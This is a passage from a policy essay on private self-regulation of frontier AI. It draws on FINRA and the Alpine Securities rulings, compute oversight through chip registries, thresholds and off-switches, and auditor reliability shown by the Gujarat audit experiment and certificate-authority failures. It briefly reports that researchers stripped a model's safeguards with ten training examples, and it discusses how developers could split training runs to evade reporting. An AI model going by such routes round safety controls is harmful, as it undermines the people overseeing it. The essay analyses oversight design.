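The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) took its present form in 2007 and has more than 3,000 member firms. Its legal basis is a 1938 law that allowed private associations of brokers to regulate their members under the Securities and Exchange Commission. A brokerage that deals with the public must now belong to such an association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary firms. Expulsion therefore puts a brokerage out of business, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association could go on making chemicals.

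The SEC inspects FINRA, can remove its directors, and must approve most of its new rules, though minor ones can take effect as soon as FINRA files them. A firm or broker that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA relies on fees from the firms it regulates and keeps the fines it imposes, but its own policy restricts how it can spend the fines. Public members must outnumber industry members on its board, a requirement that Hassabis copied for his proposal.

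FINRA can also rely on arrangements that protect customers when a firm fails. Brokerages generally have to carry a bond against theft by staff, and they pay into a fund that replaces money and shares missing from customers' accounts, up to a limit. So a dishonest firm that collapses can cost honest firms money. This gives members some interest in each other's conduct, though much less than reactor owners have.

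Some critics think FINRA is too lenient or too slow to spot fraud. Examiners from FINRA and its predecessor visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. FINRA had authority over the brokerage but not over his investment advice business, where the fraud took place. The SEC did have that authority and missed the fraud despite repeated tips, so the case is as much evidence of failure by public regulators as by private ones.

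Others think FINRA is too powerful. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that campaigns against the power of federal agencies, describes the case of Frank Black, a broker in North Carolina, in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026). FINRA took four years to investigate him and impose more than $70,000 in sanctions. The SEC took four years to decide his appeal, and both bodies took another two years to reconsider part of the case. The Alliance says that FINRA punishes hundreds of firms and brokers a year, and that in most cases the SEC's commissioners don't know about the investigation while it is going on. The group is an opponent in litigation, so its description of the SEC's supervision is one-sided, but ten years is a long time to resolve a case of this size.

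### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has tested how far a private body can use such powers. According to AltsWire's *Alpine Securities Expelled by FINRA Amid Federal Court Fight Over Regulator’s Constitutionality*, an examination in 2018 found that Alpine planned to charge customers a $5,000 monthly account fee. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop the violations. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued. FINRA believed that Alpine was defying the order, so it began a faster proceeding that could have put the firm out of business almost at once.

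Alpine relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may let a private body help a public agency only if the agency keeps control over any use of government power. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the fast procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Otherwise FINRA, a private body, could have put the firm out of business before any public official had looked at the case.

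The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's further appeal on 2 June 2025. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial* reports that FINRA filed a rule change the same day to make its procedures comply with the Alpine ruling, and labelled it "noncontroversial". The SEC has since suspended FINRA's expulsion of a crowdfunding website, citing both the Alpine ruling and the amended rules, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Stays FINRA Expulsions of Crowdfunding Portal Member*.

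FINRA kept most of its powers. A district court later dismissed Alpine's broader constitutional challenge, and AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that lawyers outside the case saw this as consistent with earlier rulings. In *Department of Enforcement vs. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2025), FINRA's internal appeal body also upheld the original expulsion, finding that Alpine had misused customers' assets, traded without authorisation and charged an unreasonable fee. But it cut the compensation Alpine owed from over $2.3 million to about $800,000, and the expulsion had to wait for SEC review.

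In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for securities fraud, and brokers now claim the same right against FINRA. *NCLA Seeks Sixth Circuit Rehearing of Jury-Trial Challenge Against SEC and FINRA* (New Civil Liberties Alliance, 2026) reports that most of an appeals panel thought the SEC had probably violated this right in the case of Eric Smith, whom the Alliance represents. The panel gave him no remedy because he had not raised the point with the SEC first. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports a petition asking the Supreme Court to take up a broker's claim that raising it there would have been futile.

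#### What this would mean for a private AI regulator

SAFA would not face Alpine's objection at first, because a company it expelled could carry on as before. The objection would arise if Congress required developers to get a private body's certificate before releasing a frontier model, much as Hassabis wanted for his second stage. A developer refused a certificate would then be shut out of the American market. The Alpine decision concerned one firm and one procedure, but it suggests that such a refusal could be open to challenge unless a public agency could review it before it took effect.

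This would protect a small developer from a body that its competitors controlled, but it would also let a reckless developer stay in business while its case was under review. A review can take longer than the gap between one frontier model and the next. Alpine applied to the SEC for review on 7 April 2025, and SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025) shows that the two sides were still filing briefs almost eight months later, on 1 December, partly because Alpine had asked for more time.

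Congress could handle urgent cases by letting the agency itself suspend a release for a few weeks while it reviewed the private body's findings. The agency would need its own experts on frontier models to do this properly. A private regulator with the power to bar companies from the market would save the government some work, but the government would still have to hire those experts.

### Which of these conditions do AI developers meet?

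| | Responsible Care, as King and Lenox studied it | INPO | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator above it | None for the code, though the EPA regulates pollution | NRC, which can close a plant | SEC, which approves rules and reviews penalties | None |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, a report to the NRC | Fines and exclusion from the market | Not set out |
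| Insurance | Membership gave informal cover against blame | Insurer requires membership | Bonds, and a fund for customers of failed firms | Not among its planned tasks |
| Secrecy | Companies assessed themselves, but the law made emissions public | Ratings are confidential, but the NRC inspects too | Final penalties are public | Undecided |
| Does one member's accident hurt all? | Yes, through reputation | Yes, severely | Partly | Partly |

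SAFA's clearest advantage is its small size, which lets its three founders watch one another. Like DuPont, all three are so prominent that they have reason to care about their industry's reputation. They also have the technical knowledge to judge one another's work, as nuclear operators do.

AI companies are less clearly hostages of each other. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring strict regulation for all of them, but smaller incidents can help competitors. When export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, its rivals kept theirs running. Unlike utilities with their own territories, AI companies sell to the same customers, and a company that teaches a competitor to test its models faster may help it release the next one sooner. Companies therefore have more incentive to cooperate on preventing rare catastrophes than on the everyday failures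 that might give warning of them.

Responsible Care came after Bhopal, INPO after Three Mile Island, and the law that created FINRA's predecessor after the Wall Street crash of 1929. SAFA's founders are trying to act before a disaster on that scale. That is to their credit, but it means they have to persuade their own managers to accept delays and costs without the fear that persuaded the utilities.

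Andrew King says in the Tuck article that effective programmes have impartial checks, a forum for changing the rules, and the threat of government regulation or pressure from outside groups to discipline their members. SAFA could provide the forum, and accredited auditors might provide the checks. The threat has to come from elsewhere, and so far it is uneven. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026, yet the White House had already dropped its plan for a body with federal oversight.

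The most serious gap is information. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it. They could identify the weaknesses of Responsible Care only because federal law made each plant report its emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent inventory, so outsiders might have no way to find out if SAFA's members improved more slowly than other developers. Compulsory public reports of incidents and test results would help even if SAFA had no other penalties, because researchers, insurers and journalists could use them to compare companies.

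FINRA's power over firms depends on the SEC and the law behind it. Without them, FINRA would still have its examiners, its rulebook and the public members on its board, but a firm that disliked a fine could resign and keep doing business.

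## Could such a body oversee large pools of compute?

ICANN can make rules for a registry because a top-level domain works only if the root lists it. AI has no equivalent of the root, because a model runs on any suitable machine. A body that wanted similar power over frontier developers would have to control something they all need, and computing hardware is the most promising candidate.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is suited to oversight. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can find it. The owner of a chip can stop other people from using it, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm or a trained model can copy it. Compute is also easy to measure, and only a few companies can make the chips.

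### What could stand in for the root?

| What a developer needs | Who controls it | Why it is weaker than the root |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and a few other designers; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them; governments that license exports | A chip keeps working after the sale, and its owner can resell it |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML, a Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits; the Dutch and American governments | A refusal affects the supply of chips only years later |
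| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others | A developer can change provider or build its own data centre |
| Electricity | Power companies, grid operators and the authorities that approve connections | A meter cannot show what the chips are computing |

The supply of AI chips is unusually concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it with the trade in nuclear equipment. Each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them need not affect phones or laptops.

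But unlike a registry, which needs its place in the root every day, a developer needs a chip seller only when it is buying chips. Belfield replies that chips go out of date so quickly that a developer has to keep buying them to stay at the frontier. A refusal to sell could therefore hold a company back over the next year or two, but the company could still finish a dangerous training run on the chips it already had.

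A standards body doesn't own any of these things, so it would need help from a company or government that does. Nvidia could write conditions into its sales contracts, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly opposed new AI regulation. Google is better placed to help than the other founders of SAFA, because it designs chips and rents out computing power as well as training models. Even so, none of the four tasks reported for SAFA concerns compute.

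### From registering a chip to imposing a penalty

Oversight of a training run would take six steps. A private body could do part of each by contract.

1. Register the chips. Each advanced chip gets an identity number, and sellers record every transfer. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Sellers could require their customers to report resales, but someone who buys a smuggled chip has signed nothing, so tracing it is a job for customs officers and police.
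2. Have data centres report. Operators tell the body where their chips are, how many they have and who is using a large number of them. Cloud companies could agree to this by contract. Only a law could compel the owner of a private data centre who declined to join.
3. Set a threshold. The body chooses the amount of training compute above which a run needs attention. Members can accept any figure they like, but it binds nobody else unless a legislature adopts it.
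4. Receive notice of a large run. The developer tells the body before training starts. Belfield would later add a written case that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plants have to provide. A cloud company's records could expose a member that failed to give notice.
5. Inspect. A contract can give inspectors the right to enter a data centre and examine a random selection of chips for tampering. Entering against the owner's will takes a state.
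6. Impose a consequence. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account. If the developer owns its data centre, the body has to persuade suppliers to stop selling to it, or ask a government to halt the run.

Cloud companies are useful at most of these steps because they already know a lot about their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries, as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. The companies would keep records, verify customers' identities and activities, protect models from theft and cut off customers who broke the rules.

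A cloud company can probably tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the training has used. It would have to look at the customer's code and data to find out what data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

Having cloud companies report on AI developers is weakest where both are part of the same business. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use too, so Google's cloud division would have to report on Google's AI laboratory. An outside inspector would have to check these reports, since the division has little reason to expose its own company.

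Cutting off a customer also works only if other cloud companies do the same. American courts are suspicious of competitors that jointly refuse to supply a rival, so Google and Microsoft would risk an antitrust case if they privately agreed to refuse a developer. A government order would avoid that problem, but only within one country. Heim and colleagues want several countries to adopt the same scheme, because a developer could otherwise move its work to a more lenient country.

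### How many chips does a large run take?

Suppose the body wants notice of any training run that uses at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer plans to reach that figure in 90 days. Each of the developer's chips delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, below the advertised maximum because chips spend some time waiting for data.

1. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for a single chip, or about 69 million chip-hours.
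2. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.
3. Dividing 2.5 × 10¹¹ by 7.8 million gives about 32,000 chips, all running for the full 90 days.

A cloud company would notice a customer who wanted 32,000 chips for three months. It could also count the chip-hours used and alert the body at, say, 7 million, a tenth of the three-month total, without looking at the customer's data. But the number of chips at any one site can fall quickly.

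| Version of the run | Training compute | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 |
| Same capability after two years of efficiency gains | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 |
| Same capability after four years of efficiency gains | 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 |
| As planned, but split equally among ten cloud companies | 10²⁵ FLOP at each | 3,200 at each |

The efficiency figures assume that required compute falls tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite. After four years, the developer would need fewer chips than the roughly 1,000 at which a data centre would need a licence in Trager and colleagues' example. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

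Meanwhile, the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A fixed threshold therefore misses models with old frontier abilities while catching more and more ordinary ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials can change that figure, but the Act has no formula for updating it.

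A threshold remains useful despite efficiency gains, which are the most common objection to governing AI through compute. The richest developers use the same gains to train better models with all the compute they can get, so new abilities are likely to appear first in the largest runs. In 2024, Belfield thought that a run might reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, or 2,000 times the example, and need as much electricity as a city of a million people. Inspectors can use a threshold to identify runs like that, but it cannot contain an ability once models trained with less compute have acquired it. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms let small developers keep up.

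#### Splitting a run

Money launderers divide large deposits into small ones to stay below a bank's reporting limit, and a developer could do the same with compute. Ansari cites an analysis by RAND, a research organisation, of the model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have hidden the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. If ten cloud companies each hosted a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP run, each would see a customer well below the threshold.

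A self-governing body could help oversee large pools of compute by collecting records of chip-hours from every cloud company and adding them up for each customer. It would also need to find out who owns each customer, since a developer could rent chips through several shell companies.

Splitting compute across sites makes training harder, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results and connections between sites are slow. This is becoming less of a problem. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. It is still unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training.

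A limit on cluster size also has gaps. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The 32,000 chips in the example deliver about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, so the cluster would not have had to be reported even if the chips' top speed were five times higher. A body would need to measure the total compute used in each run as well as the size of each cluster.

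#### Compute that a training threshold misses

Developers use their chips to run models as well as train them. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the threshold, so it doesn't have to give notice. It then has the model write a hundred answers to each difficult question and choose the best. The results may be as good as those of a model from a much larger training run. If the company uses 32,000 chips to answer questions, and each chip performs as many operations per second as it did in training, they use 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days, none of which counts towards the threshold.

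Fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For the model in the example, that is less than a day on the same cluster. A developer can also train a large "teacher" model, keep it in-house and use its answers to train a smaller one for sale. A duty to give notice before training would cover the teacher, but a rule that applied only on release would not. Ansari found almost no proposals for governing the compute that developers use to run models.

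### What can hardware verify now?

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware. Its ratings come from one author's reading of published work, so secret research may be further along. Some of the engineering estimates are also untested.

- Currently deployable: cloud companies' records, export controls, inspection visits, suspension of cloud accounts and rough monitoring of electricity use. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It was right 95 percent of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.
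- Near-term: chip registries, identity checks on customers, and checks on where a chip is. For a location check, trusted servers send the chip a coded challenge and time its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a late reply suggests that the chip is further away than its owner claims. One estimate puts the cost of such a network below $1 million over several years.
- Needing research and development: tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, and remote off-switches.
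- Speculative: chips that begin a large training run only after several parties have signed an approval.

Proof of training would let an inspector check a training run afterwards. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. The inspector would pick one interval, repeat that part of the training on a computer both sides trusted, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. Existing methods are not provably secure, and nobody has a system that works at the scale of a frontier run without prohibitive cost.

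Trusted execution environments are closer to use. These are sealed areas of a chip that can sign a statement about the code they have run. A developer could use one to prove, without showing anyone the model, that it ran a certain safety test. Nvidia's H100 chip has one, but Ansari reports that current versions do not work across several chips at once. So they could confirm a small test but not a training run on 32,000 chips.

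An off-switch on chips would come closest to the kind of control that the root provides. In one design, thousands of small circuits on each chip would count down an allowance and stop the chip unless its owner obtained a new licence. A developer would then need continuing permission to use its hardware, as a registry needs its entry in the root. Whoever issued the licences would have far more power than a chip seller does today. Nobody has built such a chip or tested it against physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that started in 2026 would take effect between about 2032 and 2034, when chipmaking may be less concentrated.

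A self-governing body could work with weaker security than a treaty between rival states would need. Its members would be companies trying to save money or time, and existing protections such as signed firmware (a chip's built-in software) could make most ways of cheating more expensive. A state with a specialised laboratory, by contrast, could take chips apart and alter them, although doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical.

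Ansari nevertheless gives industry self-regulation the shortest list of usable tools: cloud records, sealed areas on chips, access control by cloud companies, and a company's own internal licensing. This effectively rules out anything that requires new hardware or cooperation between companies. Ansari may be too pessimistic about cooperation, because a standards body exists to organise it. A shared record of chip-hours requires only that cloud companies agree to report, with no new hardware. Ansari's conclusion is more convincing for new hardware, since chipmakers have little reason to add an off-switch that their customers don't want.

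### Three designs built on compute

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and supported by a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would monitor companies and their data centres, and might eventually inspect them, whereas Trager and colleagues' organisation would certify states. It would also promote access to AI, as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy. Under the chip agreement, participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that failed to meet the agency's safeguards. A country that later complied could start buying again.

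The agreement would need the active support of only a few places at first, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This is its greatest strength, though it gives those governments control over everyone else's supply. Belfield expects that building the institutions could take years or decades. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to adopt its model agreement on inspections. The plan also assumed that domestic rules would grow steadily stricter, and it relied partly on an American order that is no longer in force.

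The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would go much further. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, wrote the proposal for Control AI, a campaign group, before the first international AI safety summit. It would restrict developers in two ways:

- Above a "moratorium threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP, only MAGIC itself could train models.
- Above a lower "danger threshold", companies would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that their model was safe before they built it.

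Governments would also prepare an emergency "kill switch", consisting of direct contacts at developers and cloud companies that could stop a run or withdraw a model. They would hold regular drills, which might include taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Even if a self-governing body rejected the rest of the plan, it could contractually require its members to hold the same drills to test whether they could stop a model in time.

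Belfield puts the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the proposed limit, so the cap would have been severe even in 2023. A company in the worked example would reach 10²⁴ FLOP with about 320 chips in 90 days, so MAGIC would have to monitor far more companies than a body with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but this did not happen.

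The mildest design is the International Compute Governance Consortium. In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (2024), Behrens, Janků and colleagues asked the G7 countries to support it. Their think tank, CFG, calls it the Global Compute Governance Consortium in a summary. Any country could join, and the member states would govern it. Owners of large clusters would report their location and capacity to a Global Compute Registry, and would identify their users and the purpose of the work. The consortium would also set and regularly adjust thresholds for high-risk training, and study the economic, social and environmental effects of how compute is distributed.

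The consortium would begin by gathering information and writing standards, and a later organisation might control access to compute. Behrens and colleagues do not specify a penalty for an owner who fails to report. A private body could still copy their registry more easily than any other part of the three designs, because cloud companies already have much of the information.

States would govern all three institutions. Companies would report to them, follow their rules and perhaps give technical advice, but none of the proposals gives companies a vote. The two designs with strong penalties, Belfield's and MAGIC, depend on export controls or national law, which a self-governing body could request but not enact.

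### Privacy and the concentration of power

Compute records can reveal a company's plans. If a developer reserved 32,000 chips from January to March, its competitors could guess when its next model would be ready. Anthropic chose to announce the delay to its next model, but a registry open to SAFA's members would have disclosed such dates whether or not the company agreed. Independent staff would therefore have to hold the records and publish only totals.

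Belfield describes a less intrusive method, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work. Sastry and colleagues would also exclude small-scale computing, which would protect most researchers and businesses. These are good answers for routine monitoring but less satisfactory for an investigation, because finding out why a chip was busy may require access to the customer's code.

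Control over compute could also give a few people a dangerous amount of power. A government could use a chip registry against its opponents, and established developers could use one against new competitors. Sastry and colleagues warn about abuses of power and leaks of commercial secrets. They recommend legal and procedural safeguards and regular reviews of which chips the rules cover. Some designers of off-switches suggest that a majority of a group of governments should have to approve a shutdown, so that no single country could disable another's chips.

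The most serious danger in having a self-governing body oversee compute is that its founders could use it to deny chips to a competitor. To reduce this danger, the body could keep the records and report violations but leave any decision to cut off supply to a public authority, whose decisions could be appealed. This would make the body slower and less independent, but a new developer would have much less to fear from it.

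Many countries have no large pool of compute to oversee. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. A body run by the owners of compute would leave most countries without a say, even though its decisions would affect which models people there could use.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

A body founded by American companies has no contract with a Chinese developer that trains on its own chips in China. The agency Belfield proposes would probably begin without China too, because of mistrust, fear of espionage and China's objections to American export controls. He argues that the chip agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the controls do not. China would have to prefer that offer to building its own chips, and strict controls may encourage it to build them.

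The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from making strong models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it claimed could rival leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. Gomes also describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, a sixth of the cluster in the worked example. One such network could supply a useful laboratory, but not a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

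Published open-weight models are a bigger problem for compute oversight. In a comment on CircleID, Mark Datysgeld writes that existing models can do a wide range of legal and illegal tasks on an ordinary graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. No registry of advanced chips would include that card. Removing a model's safeguards also takes very little compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did it with ten training examples for less than 20 cents.

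Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative will drive users to foreign providers and private machines, where nobody can monitor them. Cheap access to monitored cloud services might keep a university or hospital from switching, but it would not attract someone who wanted to avoid supervision.

Training a new frontier model still takes a large cluster, even if the developer plans to publish the weights. A body notified of the run could arrange tests before release. In the worked example, it would have the 90 days of training to prepare, plus any delay the developer accepted.

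## Who would check the auditors?

Advance notice of a training run gives a standards body time to arrange tests. Most designs leave the testing to outside auditors, who can be mistaken, careless or too eager to please a client. For example, a garment factory in Pakistan burned down in 2012, three weeks after it was certified.

### From a standard to a certificate

Suppose a developer wants a certificate stating that its new model will not help anyone culture a dangerous virus. Getting one takes four steps, plus a fifth if something goes wrong, and someone has a reason to cut corners at each step.

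1. A committee writes the standard. It needs people who have tested frontier models, many of whom work for developers and may favour a test that their own models already pass.
2. An accreditation body decides which auditors are competent. If it lives on auditors' fees, it loses money whenever it turns one away. SAFA would have a more direct conflict, because its founders would help to decide who may audit them.
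3. The developer hires an auditor, who examines the model. The auditor wants the contract again next year and may hope to sell the developer advice as well. The developer also controls how much the auditor sees.
4. The auditor issues a certificate. Narrow wording suits both sides. The auditor can certify only that the model refused 500 sample questions about viruses, and the developer can then advertise the model as safe.
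5. Somebody withdraws the certificate if the model proves dangerous. An auditor that does this admits its own mistake and probably loses the client.

The third step has the best evidence, because economists have run an experiment on it with real auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor. On paper, the system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The state regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

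Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this type of audit, most of them textile factories. They chose 233 at random to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

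- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. Auditors knew that this could happen, but not where or when.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

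To check the accuracy of audits under the old system, the researchers also sent the engineers to plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, a mixture of soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

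Low prices help to explain this. Auditors and factory managers said a plant could buy a report for as little as $200, well below the cost of three visits and the laboratory work, so some auditors presumably never took the samples.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

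An honest report could get those plants punished. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Better audits would probably have had less effect on pollution if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying a bribe, and repeat visits would achieve less if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients. The package did not end cheating. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

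### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that licences, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing certification were not enough while factories chose and paid their own auditors. Frontier developers could copy two of the changes without waiting for a law. SAFA's members could pay audit fees into a common fund, and a second team could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests.

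Random assignment would be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few organisations can test whether a frontier model helps with biological weapons. If only three were qualified, a developer would soon know all of them, and each would know that it was likely to be assigned the same developer again soon.

Measurement is a bigger difference. Gujarat's auditors and engineers used the same equipment and procedures to compare a concentration of dust with a fixed limit. AI testing has no agreed procedures or limits of this kind. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private auditors, reports that some firms run technical tests, some bring in doctors or hiring managers to judge a system's work, and others sell software that companies use to test themselves. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about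 a model because one of them thought of a better way to trick it.

A repeat test can catch an auditor who skipped the work. Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused all 500 questions about viruses. If a second team puts 100 of the same questions to a saved copy of the model and gets detailed help with 12, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The repeat test would not show whether the auditor chose good questions. Other specialists would have to judge that, and they might disagree.

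### How browser makers police certificate issuers

Website security has a similar chain of standards, audits and certificates, but companies outside the chain can reject the certificates. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser looks for a digital certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site controls that address. The browser accepts certificates only from authorities on a trusted list. With a false certificate, a criminal could pose as the bank and read the customer's password.

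The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of issuers and browser makers, writes the minimum rules for issuing certificates. A new rule needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers that vote and a majority of the browser makers that vote, so neither group can impose rules on the other. Each issuer hires an outside firm to audit it every year. The Forum cannot punish anyone, but the browser makers Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which issuers to trust, and an issuer that loses their trust has almost nothing left to sell to websites.

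DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, had passed its audits when hackers broke into it in 2011 and created more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept traffic to Google from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that July but didn't disclose it. In late August, an Iranian Gmail user noticed a browser warning and asked about it on a public forum. Investigators then found out-of-date software, no antivirus protection and a weak password that gave access to all the certificate servers. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

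Symantec was much larger, with about 30 percent of all valid certificates in 2015. That year Google caught it issuing unauthorised test certificates for google.com. In January 2017 an independent researcher found more improper certificates, and the investigation that followed showed that Symantec had let several partner companies issue certificates without proper supervision. Years of annual audits had not stopped this. Google decided to withdraw its trust, but so many websites depended on Symantec that this took until October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business for $950 million and a stake in the buyer.

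Entrust's offences were less dramatic. It broke many technical rules over several years and failed to make the improvements it had promised. In one case it was slow to replace more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required web link, because replacing them would inconvenience its customers. In June 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn. Mozilla followed, and Entrust sold its public certificate business the next year.

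In all three cases, people other than the auditors did most to expose the faults. An ordinary user raised the alarm about DigiNotar, and the researcher who investigated Symantec searched public certificate logs. Entrust's problems came out in incident reports on a Mozilla website open to everyone. Since 2018 Chrome has required issuers to record new certificates in public logs, so a bank can look for certificates it never requested.

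Browser makers also check the auditors. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese issuer, had backdated certificates to evade a security rule. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign and announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited the company. Other issuers therefore had a reason to avoid that office. An audit firm that risks this penalty has to worry about the people who read its reports as well as the client who pays for them.

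This system gives a few companies great power, and they have conflicts of interest. Google runs a certificate authority, so it competes with issuers that it can shut out, and those issuers have no independent panel to appeal to. The threat of exclusion is still credible because websites can easily buy a certificate elsewhere, much as a registrar's customers can move when ICANN ends its accreditation.

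AI's closest equivalents to browser makers are cloud companies and large business customers, which could refuse models from developers with poor audits. But the biggest cloud companies are developers themselves or have invested in one. A bank that has built its software around one model would also find switching much harder than a website does.

### AI auditing at the end of 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American plan for checking AI auditors. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with Trahan and four other members. The bill would create two outside checks.

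- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety framework.
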